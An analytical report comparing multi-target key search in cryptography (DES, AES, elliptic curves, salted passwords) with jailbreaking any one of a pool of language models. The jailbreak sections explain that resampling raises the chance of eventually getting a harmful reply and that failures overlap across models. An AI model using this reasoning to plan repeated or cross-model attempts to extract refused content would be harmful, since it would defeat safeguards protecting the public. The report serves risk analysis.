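# Does the multi-target speedup of key search carry over to jailbreaking a pool of language models?

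## The question and the four conditions behind the speedup

A multi-target attack goes after many secrets at once when the attacker needs only one of them. Such attacks are old and well understood in cryptanalysis, the study of breaking ciphers. If M people each hold a secret key and any one of the keys will do, the attacker can expect to find one in roughly 1/M of the guesses needed to find a particular key. Companies now offer the public many language models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and a person who wants a harmful answer also needs only one model to give it. Whether the same speedup applies to models depends on whether they meet the conditions that produce it for keys.

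### Ciphers, keys and guesses

A cipher is a procedure for turning a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext, and back. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the procedure, so secrecy depends on the key, a string of bits that the sender and receiver share and that selects one of an enormous number of possible scramblings. An attacker with no better method can use exhaustive key search, or brute force, which an Open University course text describes as trying every key until the result is intelligible.

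The search is easier when the attacker has a known plaintext, which is a message in both readable and encrypted form (for example, the fixed bytes that begin many types of file). The attacker can then test each guess mechanically by encrypting the message under the guessed key and checking whether the ciphertext matches.

This report calls one such test a trial and measures work in trials. IEEE's reference page *Brute force attacks* says that finding a key of n bits takes up to 2^n trials, and 2^(n−1) on average. At a trillion trials a second, an attacker can try every 56-bit key in 20 hours, but trying every 128-bit key would take about 10^19 years.

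Suppose that M users have each encrypted the same known message under their own key, and an attacker has collected all M ciphertexts. The attacker encrypts the message under a guessed key and looks the result up in the list. This is a shared trial, because a single encryption tests the guess against every user with almost no extra computation. A guess has a 1 in 2^n chance of matching a particular user's key, but an M in 2^n chance of matching somebody's. In *Break a dozen secret keys, get a million more for free* (2015), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein describes this as merging work across a batch, so that each guess becomes M times as effective. Eli Biham's *How to decrypt or even substitute DES-encrypted messages in 2^28 steps* (2003) applies the idea to DES, an older standard cipher with 2^56 possible keys.

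### Refusals and jailbreaks

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every candidate in its vocabulary, and the software running it usually draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely candidates. Developers who train a model to refuse harmful requests make refusals more likely, but they seldom reduce the probability of all other replies to exactly zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that for many harmful requests, the probability of a harmful reply is low but not zero.

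So a model can refuse a request and then answer the same request when it is sent again. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to each of four small open models, repeating each request twenty times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one type of reply (refusal, partial answer or full answer). Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely candidate, 5% to 12% did, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding and noise in the grading. Much of the variation came from requests whose harmfulness is debatable. The type of reply varied for 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted text, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

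A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce harmful content it was trained to refuse. Because of sampling, a single refusal is weak evidence that an input does not work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success within K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K,

and the average wait for the first success is 1/p attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, work the formula through for p = 0.01: one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and 90 attempts succeed at least once about 60% of the time, although no single attempt has become any more effective.

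In both key search and jailbreaking, the attacker has a pool of M targets and needs to break only one. A target is a key or a deployed model, and a trial is one encryption or one query. Breaking any one of M keys takes about M times fewer trials than breaking a particular key. Does the same speedup apply to jailbreaking any one of M models?

### Two kinds of cost

A speedup here can mean fewer trials to first success or fewer trials per success. Trials to first success is the expected number of trials until any target in the pool breaks. Trials per success is the total number of trials divided by the number of targets broken, and it matters to an attacker who wants to break many.

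Take a toy cipher with 1,000 possible keys and ten users whose keys all differ. Someone after one particular user's key, trying keys without repeats, needs about 500 trials on average. Someone content with any of the ten keys, and able to share trials, needs about 91. If that attacker carries on until all ten have fallen, the bill comes to about 910 trials, which is again 91 per key. Both costs have dropped, and by the same factor. (The factor is 5.5 and not 10, because a search without repeats for a single key ends halfway through on average. The chance of a hit on the opening guess does rise exactly tenfold, and so does the speed of an attacker who guesses at random with repeats. For large M the difference between M and M/2 hardly matters.)

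The work needed to find the first key and the average work per key need not fall together. Bernstein compares attacks on 2^20 users, about a million, under two systems that people commonly rate as equally strong. With 80-bit cipher keys, the attacker finds the first key after about 2^60 trials and all million after 2^80, an average of 2^60 per key. With 160-bit keys in elliptic-curve cryptography, a public-key method based on points on a curve, the first key still takes 2^80 operations. Finding all million takes 2^90, or 2^70 per key. Attacking them together therefore cuts the average work per key by a factor of about a thousand, but doesn't make the first key any easier to find. In Bernstein's view, a designer can ignore that saving if the first key is out of reach, because the attacker will never get to the second. Reducing the work needed for the first success is more dangerous, because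 it can make an infeasible attack feasible.

### What the speedup depends on

Four things are true of the key search that are easy to overlook, because with ciphers they come for free.

The speedup depends mostly on the condition that one trial checks every target. A query to a language model goes to that model alone, so trying the same input on M models takes M queries. Suppose that M models are equally hard to break and that each query to any of them succeeds with probability p. The expected wait is then 1/p queries, whether the attacker sends them all to one model or spreads them over the pool. In this idealised case, there is no speedup. The nearest thing to a shared trial is transfer, where an input that broke one model also breaks another. Transfer can save an attacker the labour of finding a new input, but the attacker must still query the second model. It therefore affects the effort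 per success more than the effort needed for the first success.

One condition is that the targets are independent and equally hard. Users of a sound cipher draw their keys at random, so failing to find one user's key doesn't lower the chance of finding the next user's. If a manufacturer had shipped all M devices with the same key, pooling them would gain the attacker nothing. Independence is rarer among things that people design. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programs written separately for one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. It also reports a more recent test of programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 problems. Those programs also tended to fail together, and a majority vote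 among five of them delivered less than half of the improvement in reliability that independent errors would have allowed. Both results concern programming mistakes. Refusals come from a separate stage of training, so they could overlap more or less than programming mistakes do.

The speedup also depends on the targets being equally hard to break. If one model in the pool is far weaker than the rest, the pool is about as hard to break as that model, and the number of other models makes little difference.

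The speedup also requires that the attacker recognise a success at once. In key search with a known plaintext, the attacker only has to check whether the ciphertext matches. A model's reply is harder to judge because it may be evasive, incomplete or confidently wrong, and a person who needs the answer because they lack the expertise is badly placed to tell. Researchers face a similar difficulty. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether models refuse risky biology questions, counts a reply as an answer if it contains the requested information, whether or not that information is accurate or usable. Even with this simpler criterion, its three automatic graders agreed on only about 96% of replies.

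An attacker with captured ciphertexts searches on private hardware, where the key's owner cannot see the work, and the key stays the same throughout. Queries to a hosted model run on the developer's servers, where the developer can see them. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, summarising the International AI Safety Report, lists input and output filters and post-release tracking tools among the usual safeguards, in addition to training. A hosted model can also change during an attack. When Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models a few weeks after the original runs, refusal rates had moved by 12 to 28 percentage points in three of them, up in one and down in two. Models whose weights anyone can download are the exception, because an attacker can run a fixed copy on private hardware without being observed.

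### Measuring how failures overlap

Studies that give several models the same requests mostly provide evidence about two of the conditions, independence and equal difficulty. Three quantities summarise their results. A model fails on a request when it gives a harmful answer. The union rate is the share of requests on which at least one model in the pool fails, and the joint failure rate is the share on which every model fails. Pool gain is the union rate divided by the failure rate of the weakest model, the one that fails most often. A pool gain of 1 means the other models fail only on requests where the weakest model also fails.

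In this invented example three models receive ten requests, once each, and H marks a harmful answer.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | H | H | H | H | – | – | – | – | – | – | 40% |
| Model B | H | H | – | – | H | – | – | – | – | – | 30% |
| Model C | H | – | – | – | – | H | – | – | – | – | 20% |
| At least one model | H | H | H | H | H | H | – | – | – | – | 60% (union rate) |
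| Every model | H | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 10% (joint failure rate) |

The weakest model is A, and the pool gain is 60 / 40 = 1.5. If the three models failed independently at these rates, the union rate would be about 66% and the joint failure rate about 2%, so the invented models' failures overlap somewhat more than they would by chance.

The limits are easiest to see when failure rates are equal. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, imagine three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten good job candidates. If all three reject the same two, those two can't get a job at any of them. If each rejects a different pair, every candidate is still accepted somewhere, although no company has become more accurate. In the jailbreaking version, the companies are models and the wrongful rejections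 are harmful answers. Identical failures then give a union rate of 20%, a joint failure rate of 20% and a pool gain of 1. Failures that never coincide give a union rate of 60%, a joint failure rate of zero and a pool gain of 3, the maximum for three models. Independent failures would give a pool gain of about 2.4. The union rate is what matters to an attacker, who needs only one model to fail, whereas a job-seeker is more concerned with the joint failure rate.

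The ceiling of M is a case of the union bound, under which the chance that at least one of several models produces something harmful is at most the sum of their separate chances. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this bound.Holding each of W models to a risk of ε/W is therefore enough to hold the group to a total risk of ε.

That describes the risk when an attacker queries every model, which takes more queries than attacking one. In the table, Model A alone covers four requests for ten queries. Adding the other two models covers two more requests for twenty more queries. Even at the ceiling, where pool gain is 3, the attacker has made three times as many queries. Pool gain measures how many more requests a pool opens up, and it can be large even when the number of queries needed for a first success has not fallen.

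Toups and colleagues compared the errors of commercial image, speech and text classifiers with what independent errors would produce, and joint failures were more common than that in all eleven datasets. On one set of spoken digits, three systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on under 3% of the recordings, but they all failed on 13%. This could happen even if the systems had nothing in common, because some recordings may simply be harder. The researchers chose not to correct for difficulty, on the ground that what is hard depends on who is trying. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that an apparent excess of agreement can almost disappear with a different baseline or a different selection of models and test items. The explanation for joint failures doesn't change the union rate for an attacker, but the baseline matters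 for predicting what the next model will add.

### What researchers have counted so far

No published study appears to have measured how the work needed for a first successful jailbreak changes with the number of models in a pool. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. This measures the work needed for a first success, but only against a single model. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) define a measure for pools, the smallest number of distinct attacks that together compromise a chosen share of the models, but it leaves out the work of finding those attacks.

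BioTIER comes closest. Marshall and colleagues gave 52 models 398 requests that a model ought to refuse, without using any jailbreak. The most permissive model answered 95.2% of them, and other models answered nine of the 19 it refused, which raised the panel's coverage to 97.5%. Six models were enough to reach that coverage. The pool gain is 1.02, and it could not have exceeded 1.05 because the most permissive model left so few requests unanswered. The figure therefore reflects the models' unequal difficulty at least as much as their overlapping failures. Each model received each request ten times, and the study counted a request as answered if the model refused it no more than six times. The study did not record how many queries an attacker would have needed to get a first answer.

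## Finding one DES or AES key among many

For ciphers, we can calculate how the work needed for a first success changes with the number of targets by counting keys. DES turns one 64-bit block of text into another using one of 2^56 possible keys, so finding a particular key takes 2^55 trials on average. Eli Biham showed in *How to decrypt or even substitute DES-encrypted messages in 2^28 steps* that an attacker who will accept anyone's key may need only 2^28 trials, about 268 million.

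### Biham's attack on DES

The attack starts from a message, such as a standard opening to a bank transfer, that the attacker knows and that many people have encrypted under different keys. The attacker collects 2^28 ciphertexts of this message, which take up about two gigabytes at eight bytes each, and sorts them. The attacker then makes 2^28 shared trials, each of which encrypts the message under a random DES key. If a result is in the list, the guessed key is almost certainly the one used by the sender of the matching ciphertext.

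Each guess meets every ciphertext in the list, which makes 2^28 × 2^28 = 2^56 pairings of a guessed key with a user's key. Any one pairing matches with a chance of 1 in 2^56, so the attacker can expect one match. (An expected count of one is no guarantee. The chance of at least one match is about 63%, and doubling the number of guesses raises it to about 86%.)

Finding any one of the keys takes 2^27, or 134 million, times fewer trials than finding one chosen key. At a trillion trials a second, the search time falls from ten hours for 2^55 trials to about a quarter of a millisecond for 2^28. Almost all the work is then in gathering the ciphertexts.

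That labour is why the attack uses only 2^28 targets. With 2^20 ciphertexts the attacker needs 2^36 guesses, and with 2^36 ciphertexts only 2^20 guesses, because the two numbers always multiply to 2^56. If collecting a ciphertext takes about as much work as making a guess, the total work is lowest when both numbers equal the square root of the number of keys. Biham concludes that, in general, the theoretical strength of a block cipher can't exceed the square root of the size of its key space. This limit applies to electronic codebook mode, the simplest way of using a block cipher, in which a given block under a given key always produces the same ciphertext.

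The attacker can instead make the guesses first, store the results, and check each new ciphertext against them as it arrives. A match then exposes a key that its owner is still using. Biham points out that the attacker could use such a key to replace a message with a more profitable one, such as an order to pay a million into the attacker's account.

Triple-DES applies DES three times with three separate keys, for a total of 168 key bits. Exhaustive search for a particular triple-DES key takes 2^167 trials on average. Biham's figure for finding one key among many is 2^84, again the square root of the number of possible keys. Performing 2^84 triple encryptions is impractical, and no one has 2^84 ciphertexts of the same message to compare them with, so the attack on triple-DES is only of theoretical interest. The same attack is much closer to practical against DES.

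### The general rule

This argument applies to any cipher. If a cipher has N possible keys and M users hold different ones, a random guess matches one of their keys with probability M/N, so the first success takes about N/M guesses.

An attacker who never tries the same key twice does slightly better. Imagine all N keys written out in the order in which the attacker will try them. The M target keys fall at random places in this line and cut the remaining N − M keys into M + 1 stretches: one before the first target, one after the last, and the others in between. By symmetry every stretch has the same average length, (N − M)/(M + 1). The attacker works through the first stretch and then hits a target on the next guess, which on average takes

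(N − M)/(M + 1) + 1 = (N + 1)/(M + 1)

guesses. A toy cipher with 16-bit keys has 65,536 of them. With 256 targets, the average is 65,537/257, or about 255 guesses. With a single target it is 65,537/2, or nearly 32,769.

Two users may happen to choose the same key, which leaves one fewer distinct target. Among 256 users drawing at random from 65,536 keys, the average number of pairs with the same key is about one half, and the same is true of 2^28 users drawing from the 2^56 keys of DES. Losing one target among hundreds or millions has no noticeable effect on the search.

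The number of guesses needed varies widely around its average. In the toy case, about one search in ten ends within 27 guesses, and about one in twenty takes more than 768. At first, the chance of success grows in proportion to the number of guesses, so an attacker who makes only a tenth of the expected number has about a one in ten chance of finding a key.

### Telling a true match from a false one

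A wrong key can produce the right ciphertext by coincidence. DES outputs 64 bits, so a wrong key has a 1 in 2^64 chance of giving a particular user's ciphertext. Biham's attack makes 2^56 pairings of a trial key with a user's ciphertext, so the attacker should expect, on average, one true match and only 2^56/2^64 = 1/256 false matches.

DES has this comfortable margin because its block is eight bits longer than its key, and other ciphers lack it. Triple-DES has the same 64-bit block but a 168-bit key, so comparing single blocks across 2^168 pairings would give 2^104 false matches, too many to pick out the true one. The attacker would have to know three consecutive blocks of the message and compare all 192 bits at once, which reduces the expected number of false matches to one in 17 million. AES blocks and the shortest AES keys are both 128 bits long, so the attacker should expect one false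 match for every true one and needs a second known block to tell them apart. In each case, a little more known text lets the attacker be certain of a match, which is a much better position than that of someone trying to decide whether a model's answer is correct.

### A trillion AES keys

AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, has been the main US standard cipher since 2001. *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha, 2021), written for NIST, the US standards institute, surveys two decades of attempts to break it. The fastest attack in the survey on a single key of full AES-128, the version with 128-bit keys, takes as long as 2^125.87 encryptions, which is four to five times faster than trying all 2^128 keys.

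A large batch of targets helps an attacker far more than twenty years of research into the cipher's internal structure. Bernstein (2015) considers 2^40 (about a trillion) AES-128 keys, all used to encrypt the same block. That many keys is plausible because a web browser agrees on a new key for each connection. By the N/M rule, the attacker should find a first key within 2^88 guesses and about a thousand keys within 2^98.

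Cryptographers disagree about whether anyone can make that many guesses. In April 2022 Yehuda Lindell wrote that a computation on the scale of AES-128 was far out of range for everyone, even if it broke millions of keys at once. Bernstein (2022) replied that 2^98 guesses against 2^40 keys was large but feasible, and that users whose data leaked would be right to blame Lindell. The two were partly talking about different computations. Lindell had in mind an enormous search whose work the attacker amortizes over many keys. Bernstein argued that with enough targets the attacker can find at least one key and stop long before the end of that search.

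Bernstein's own estimates allow a rough check. *Curve25519 security level is better than stated in RFC 7748* (Bernstein, 2022) estimates that one AES-128 guess takes less than 2^15 bit operations (elementary steps of a digital circuit) and that the whole Bitcoin network performs around 2^111 bit operations a year. The 2^88 guesses for the first key would therefore equal at most a day and a half of the network's total effort, and the 2^98 guesses for the thousandth up to four years. Bitcoin machines can't run AES, so this compares only the scale of the work. Still, it suggests that the first key is within reach of a very rich attacker and that calling the search for the thousandth "feasible" is generous. Searching for one chosen AES-128 key, at 2^127 guesses, would equal up to two billion years of the network's effort.

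### Keeping the comparison cheap

All of this assumes that looking up a result in the list takes almost no work. With 2^40 ciphertexts of 16 bytes, the list takes up about 18 terabytes, and searching it 2^88 times from thousands of processors could easily take more work than the encryptions. Bernstein addresses this problem with distinguished points, an idea he credits to Ronald Rivest.

A distinguished point is a value with some property that is quick to check, such as beginning with 20 zero bits. *Parallel Collision Search with Cryptanalytic Applications* (van Oorschot and Wiener, 1996) describes a general search method that uses distinguished points. Each processor starts from some value and applies a fixed function to it, then to each result in turn, producing a trail of values. It reports to the central list only when the trail reaches a distinguished point. If two trails reach the same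 value, they are identical from then on, because the function always gives the same result for the same input. They therefore end at the same distinguished point, which appears in the central list as a match.

For AES-128, the function encrypts the known block under a given key. The output is 128 bits long, the same length as a key, so it can serve as the next guess. The attacker runs one trail from each user's ciphertext and many more from random starting keys. If a random trail reaches a user's secret key, its next value is that user's ciphertext. From there it follows the trail that started from that ciphertext, so both end at the same distinguished point. The attacker then reruns the random trail and reads off the key, which is the value just before the ciphertext.

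If a distinguished point begins with 20 zero bits, about one value in a million qualifies, and traffic to the central list falls about a millionfold. Running a trail of about 2^20 steps from each of 2^40 ciphertexts takes an extra 2^60 encryptions, which is trivial beside the 2^88 needed for the search. According to van Oorschot and Wiener, pooling distinguished points also lets m processors find collisions m times as fast as one, while the earlier practice of searching separately gave a speedup of only √m.

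### Message authentication codes

The attack also works against message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC is a short tag that the sender computes from a message and a secret key, so that a receiver with the same key can tell whether anyone has altered the message. Users with different keys will produce different tags for the same message, and an attacker can use those tags in place of ciphertexts. *Another Look at Tightness* (Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar, 2011) describes an attacker who asks 2^20 users to tag one fixed message and then finds one of their keys with about 2^60 MAC computations. The keys are 80 bits long, so having 2^20 targets reduces the search from about 2^80 computations to about 2^60. Bernstein considers the attack quite serious because the MAC, a version of the widely used HMAC design, complied fully with NIST's standard.

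Chatterjee and colleagues examined what the attack revealed about security proofs. By a standard argument, a MAC that is safe for one user is also safe for M users, but the guarantee for M users is M times weaker. An attacker can exploit this loss against the MAC, so it is not just a defect of the proof. A designer who picks a key length for one user and trusts the proof to cover the rest therefore gets less security than intended.

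Later work takes the many-user attack as a baseline. *Revisiting the Security of DbHtS MACs*, by Shen, Wang and colleagues, credits Biham with introducing, for secret-key ciphers, the idea that an attacker succeeds by compromising any one user. It notes that for any function with a k-bit key, an attacker who sees q outputs and makes p trial computations has an advantage of at least pq/2^(k+2). Advantage runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the attacker can tell the function's outputs from random ones. For Bernstein's 2^40 targets and 2^88 guesses, the advantage is at least 1/4, however good the cipher is.

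### Why elliptic-curve keys behave differently

Attacking many elliptic-curve keys at once does not reduce the work of finding the first one, even though anyone can look up millions of public keys. This is because an attacker with a single key can already generate as many targets as the attack can use.

A user's secret key is a number k, and the public key is the point kP, which is a fixed point P added to itself k times. Computing kP from k is easy, but recovering k from kP is hard. An attacker can add rP to the public key for a random number r, which gives a new point, (k + r)P. Repeating this with different values of r produces a pool of shifted copies of one key. The attacker also computes gP for guessed numbers g. When one of these points matches a shifted copy, g equals k + r, and subtracting r gives k. Because the attacker can make both the pool and the list of guesses as long as needed,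 finding a match takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys, even with only one public key to attack.

For a 160-bit key that is 2^80 operations. Later keys do get cheaper, because the number of collisions grows with the square of the work. After T operations in a system of N keys, the attacker has made on the order of T² pairings and can expect about T²/N collisions. A million collisions therefore take only a thousand times as long as one. Bernstein tabulates the number of keys an attacker can expect to find among 2^20 users:

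| Operations spent | 80-bit cipher keys | 160-bit elliptic-curve keys |
|---|---|---|
| 2^50 | 1/2^10 | 1/2^60 |
| 2^60 | 1 | 1/2^40 |
| 2^70 | 2^10 | 1/2^20 |
| 2^80 | 2^20 (all) | 1 |
| 2^90 | all | 2^20 (all) |

The right-hand column falls much faster when the budget is too small to expect a first success. An attacker with a tenth of the necessary budget has about a 1 in 10 chance against the cipher keys but only about a 1 in 100 chance against the elliptic-curve keys. In *128 Bits of Security and 128 Bits of Security*, Loup uses this difference to explain why one phrase can describe two quite different levels of safety. A machine that makes 2^96 guesses has about one chance in four million of finding any of 1,024 AES-128 keys. The same machine has a 1 in 2^64 chance against a problem of the elliptic-curve kind with the same nominal strength.

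This difference is not apparent when the attacker has only one key to break. Bernstein estimates that breaking one AES-128 key takes under 2^142 bit operations and that breaking one key on Curve25519, a widely used 255-bit curve, takes about 2^145, or roughly ten times as many. But an attacker with 2^40 target keys of each kind and enough computing power for 2^100 guesses will break thousands of AES keys and almost certainly no elliptic-curve keys. These results assume known attacks on ordinary computers, and a large quantum computer would break elliptic-curve keys outright. Bernstein (2025) observes in *Is elliptic-curve cryptography safe?* that, against ordinary computers, the elliptic-curve problem has kept its security level much better than the alternatives.

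One of those alternatives shows another pattern. Many web servers once agreed keys by an older method that relies on arithmetic with a large prime number, and large numbers of them used the same prime. In the Logjam attack of 2015, researchers did one long computation that depended only on the prime, and could then break an individual connection that used a 512-bit prime in about a minute. Most of the work came before the first break and almost no extra work was needed for the next, much as a jailbreak that took weeks to find might work immediately on a second model. Having more servers to choose from didn't shorten the long computation. Bernstein warns against reading too much into the shared prime, because attackers can also work in batches against systems that have no such number in common, and a batch attack that exists isn't necessarily practical.

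RSA is a public-key system whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Bernstein and Tanja Lange have shown that factoring many sufficiently large numbers together takes less work per number than factoring them one at a time. They don't know how large the numbers must be, or how much work an attacker would save at the sizes people use.

A pool of equally hard models with no shared trials resembles the elliptic-curve case in that extra targets don't reduce the work needed for the first success.

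### The cost per key and the cost of the first key

Some people would choose key sizes by asking whether an attack would be profitable. In 2000 the cryptographer Robert Silverman argued that nobody would spend $10 million to break a key worth $10,000, and concluded that 768-bit RSA keys were more than adequate for many purposes. Bernstein calls this the "attacker economist" approach. It appeals to designers because they have to rule out only profitable attacks, so they can use shorter keys, which make systems faster.

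Bernstein objects that attackers don't always weigh the costs and benefits, that a victim's loss can far exceed the attacker's gain, and that the value of a key is hard to establish because it depends on everything the key protects. His main objection is that the economists treat the published price of breaking one key as the price per key, when the attacker may be breaking a million together. Silverman's $10 million might pay for breaking a whole batch. Ian Grigg and Peter Gutmann made the assumption explicit in a later paper, though nobody had shown it to be true. They wrote that even after a massive effort had broken one 1,024-bit key, the millions of others would stay safe until someone repeated the effort for each.

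The same mistake is possible with a single key. An early draft of the standard for a MAC called UMAC gave the chance of forging a tag as 1 in 2^60 and concluded that an attacker who made 2^60 attempts would probably get one right. Bernstein pointed out that the attacker would probably get at least 2^58 right, because a few lucky forgeries reveal enough about the secret to forge at will.

Bernstein recommends that designers choose keys long enough that an attacker with the available resources has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking any of them, rather than calculate the work per key more carefully. With keys that long, the work needed to break later ones never matters. This seems right for a single determined attacker. The average work per key still matters to a criminal who breaks keys in bulk and has the resources to break the first one, and it would matter in the same way to someone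 collecting harmful answers in bulk.

An attacker who makes 2^88 guesses against a trillion AES-128 keys will probably find at least one, but the chance of finding any particular user's key is still about one in a trillion. A user who cares only about their own messages therefore faces no more risk than if theirs were the only key attacked. The risk is greater for a company responsible for all trillion keys, and for anyone who would be harmed by the loss of any one of them. This difference helps explain both Lindell's confidence and Bernstein's alarm. A jailbreak can harm people who have no connection to the jailbroken model, so the relevant risk is that at least one model in the pool is jailbroken.

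### Longer keys and other remedies

Lengthening the key is an easy way to defend a cipher against batch attacks. Each extra bit doubles N, the number of possible keys, which offsets a doubling in the number of targets. According to Loup, an attacker who targets M keys at once and accepts a one-in-C chance of success needs about N/(M × C) guesses. If the attacker can make 2^100 guesses against 2^40 targets, and C is set to Bernstein's standard of a billion (about 2^30), the key must have at least 100 + 40 + 30 = 170 bits. AES-192 meets this requirement, but AES-128 falls 42 bits short.

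AES with 256-bit keys has a large security margin against multi-target search. Finding the first key among a trillion targets takes 2^216 guesses, and even if the attacker could gather as many ciphertexts as Biham's square-root limit calls for, the work would still be 2^128. The longer key requires more computation to encrypt each block, with 14 rounds instead of the 10 in AES-128. Elliptic-curve users accepted a similar burden long ago, since their keys have always had to be twice as long as the security level they aim for.

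Official guidance has changed more for elliptic curves than for ciphers. In 2007 NIST ruled out 160-bit elliptic-curve keys after 2010, evidently because an attack needing only 2^80 operations was no longer hard enough. Bernstein objects that NIST went on recommending AES-128, even though 2^80 operations will also find one of 2^48 AES-128 keys. Mouha accepts that attacks on many keys "may drastically erode security claims" but leaves the matter to a separate review of how people use the cipher, because some uses may avoid the problem.

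A designer can also make the attacker find two keys at once. Shen and colleagues study MACs that use one key to condense the message and another to produce the tag. They prove that the security of several such designs doesn't decline as the number of users grows, because correctly guessing one of a user's keys is useless without the other.

The designer can also stop the attacker from sharing trials across users. Chaining modes combine the first block of a message with a starting value before encrypting it. If every user picks that value at random, the cipher receives a different input from each of them even when they all send the same message. The attacker must then perform a trillion encryptions to test one guessed key against a trillion users. Biham showed that chaining modes may still be vulnerable in some cases. Password systems also prevent shared trials by mixing a random value, known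 as a salt, into each password.

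## Password files with and without salts

A salt stops an attacker from checking one guess against many passwords at once, but leaves each password as easy to guess as before. Comparing password files with and without salts therefore shows how much of the multi-target speedup comes from shared trials.

### One hash for the whole file

Most websites store each password as a hash, a fixed-length string that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. When someone logs in, the website hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file of hashes can test guesses the same way on their own hardware, with no limit on failed attempts. According to NIST, a modern PC can make 100 billion guesses a second.

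Suppose the file holds 1,000 accounts and 1% of people use the same password, so ten of the accounts have it. If the website only hashes passwords, equal passwords have equal hashes. The thief hashes the common password once, looks for the result in the file and finds all ten accounts. Against a single account, that hash would have a 1% chance of success. One trial therefore opens ten accounts on average instead of 0.01, which is the full 1,000-fold speedup for 1,000 targets.

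Morris and Thompson (1979), in *Password Security*, described this problem in early versions of the Unix operating system. Processing one guess took 1.25 milliseconds, and checking the result against every password in a file, or in files from many computers, added essentially no time. A five-minute dictionary search found about a third of the 3,289 passwords they had collected. The much larger password file stolen from LinkedIn also had no salts. *The Cryptographic Implications of the LinkedIn Data Breach* (2017) reports that over a million users had chosen "123456", so computing one hash was enough to find them all.

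### One hash for each account

In Morris and Thompson's remedy, the system picks a random number, the salt, whenever a user sets a password. It combines the salt with the password before hashing and stores the salt beside the result. Two users with the same password then almost always have different hashes. The thief can read the salts, but hashing a guess with one account's salt tests that guess against only that account.

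For the file of 1,000 accounts, the thief's work on the common password changes as follows:

| | Without salts | With salts |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes to check the password against every account | 1 | 1,000 |
| Average hashes until the first account opens | 1 | 91 |
| Accounts opened in the end | 10 | 10 |
| Hashes per account opened | 0.1 | 100 |

The figure of 91 is 1,001/11, from the same formula used for ten target keys among 1,000. In a file of a million accounts with the same 1% share, the average is 100, so adding salted accounts at that share does not bring the first success any closer. Without salts, the same growth would let a single hash open 10,000 accounts instead of ten.

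Salts must be long enough that few accounts share one. The original Unix salt had 12 bits, which allowed 4,096 values. In a file of a million accounts, about 244 would share each value, and the thief could test a guess against all 244 with one hash. The current US standard requires at least 32 bits, which allows about four billion values.

Salts also hide which users have the same password. Bonneau, in *The science of guessing* (2012), could count how often each password occurred in a leak of about 550,000 unsalted hashes from the gaming site Battlefield Heroes, but not among nearly a million salted hashes from the blogging site Gawker. A thief also can't hash a dictionary in advance for a salted file, because the list would need a separate entry for each word with every possible salt.

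Salting doesn't make an individual password harder to find, as Morris and Thompson acknowledged. They distinguished an attacker who wants one particular password, usually the administrator's, from one who wants as many passwords as possible from as many systems as possible, and said that most of their work served to frustrate the second. *Passwords* (2020) goes further, saying that salting doesn't slow an attacker who wants only one or a few accounts. That is not strictly true of a thief who will take any account, since the table shows a rise from one hash to 91. But the difference hardly matters in practice, because even with a slow hash that limits the thief to 40,000 guesses a second, 91 hashes take about two milliseconds.

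### What multi-instance security demands

*Multi-Instance Security and its Application to Password-Based Cryptography* (Bellare, Tessaro and Ristenpart, 2011) gave the first proof that salting works, decades after it had become standard practice. The paper studies password-based encryption, in which software combines a password with a salt, hashes the result c times in a row, and uses the output as a key to encrypt a message. The repetition makes each guess c times as slow. If users choose from a dictionary of N passwords, finding one user's password takes up to cN hashes. Finding the passwords of m users still takes about cN hashes without salts, but takes mcN with them.

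Proving this required a definition of security under which an attacker wins only by breaking all m instances. The existing definition, multi-user security, counts an attacker as successful after breaking just one. Under that definition, a system can never be more secure with many users than with one, so the definition can't measure the benefit of salts.

Their definition is a game in which each of m users has a hidden coin toss. For each user, the attacker submits pairs of messages and receives an encryption of one message from each pair, selected according to that user's coin. At the end, the attacker must say whether the total number of heads is odd or even. An attacker who has worked out every coin but one still has only a 50% chance of being right, so breaking only some of the users gives no advantage. The attacker may also ask for some users' keys and then has to break only the rest.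 Without this option, a system could pass the test even if half of its keys offered no security, as long as the other half were strong.

Bellare and colleagues prove that, leaving out negligible terms, an attacker who computes q hashes has an advantage of at most

ε + (q/mcN)^m,

where ε is the advantage of a similar attacker against the underlying cipher with a properly random key. Take a dictionary of a million passwords, 1,000 repetitions and 1,000 users. An attacker who computes a billion hashes is certain to find any one chosen password. Finding all of them takes up to a trillion, and for an attacker who computes nine-tenths of that number, the second term is 0.9^1000, or less than one in 10^45. The same attacker could have broken 900 of the accounts with that work. For an attacker who wants only some of the passwords, the necessary work grows roughly in proportion to the number wanted.

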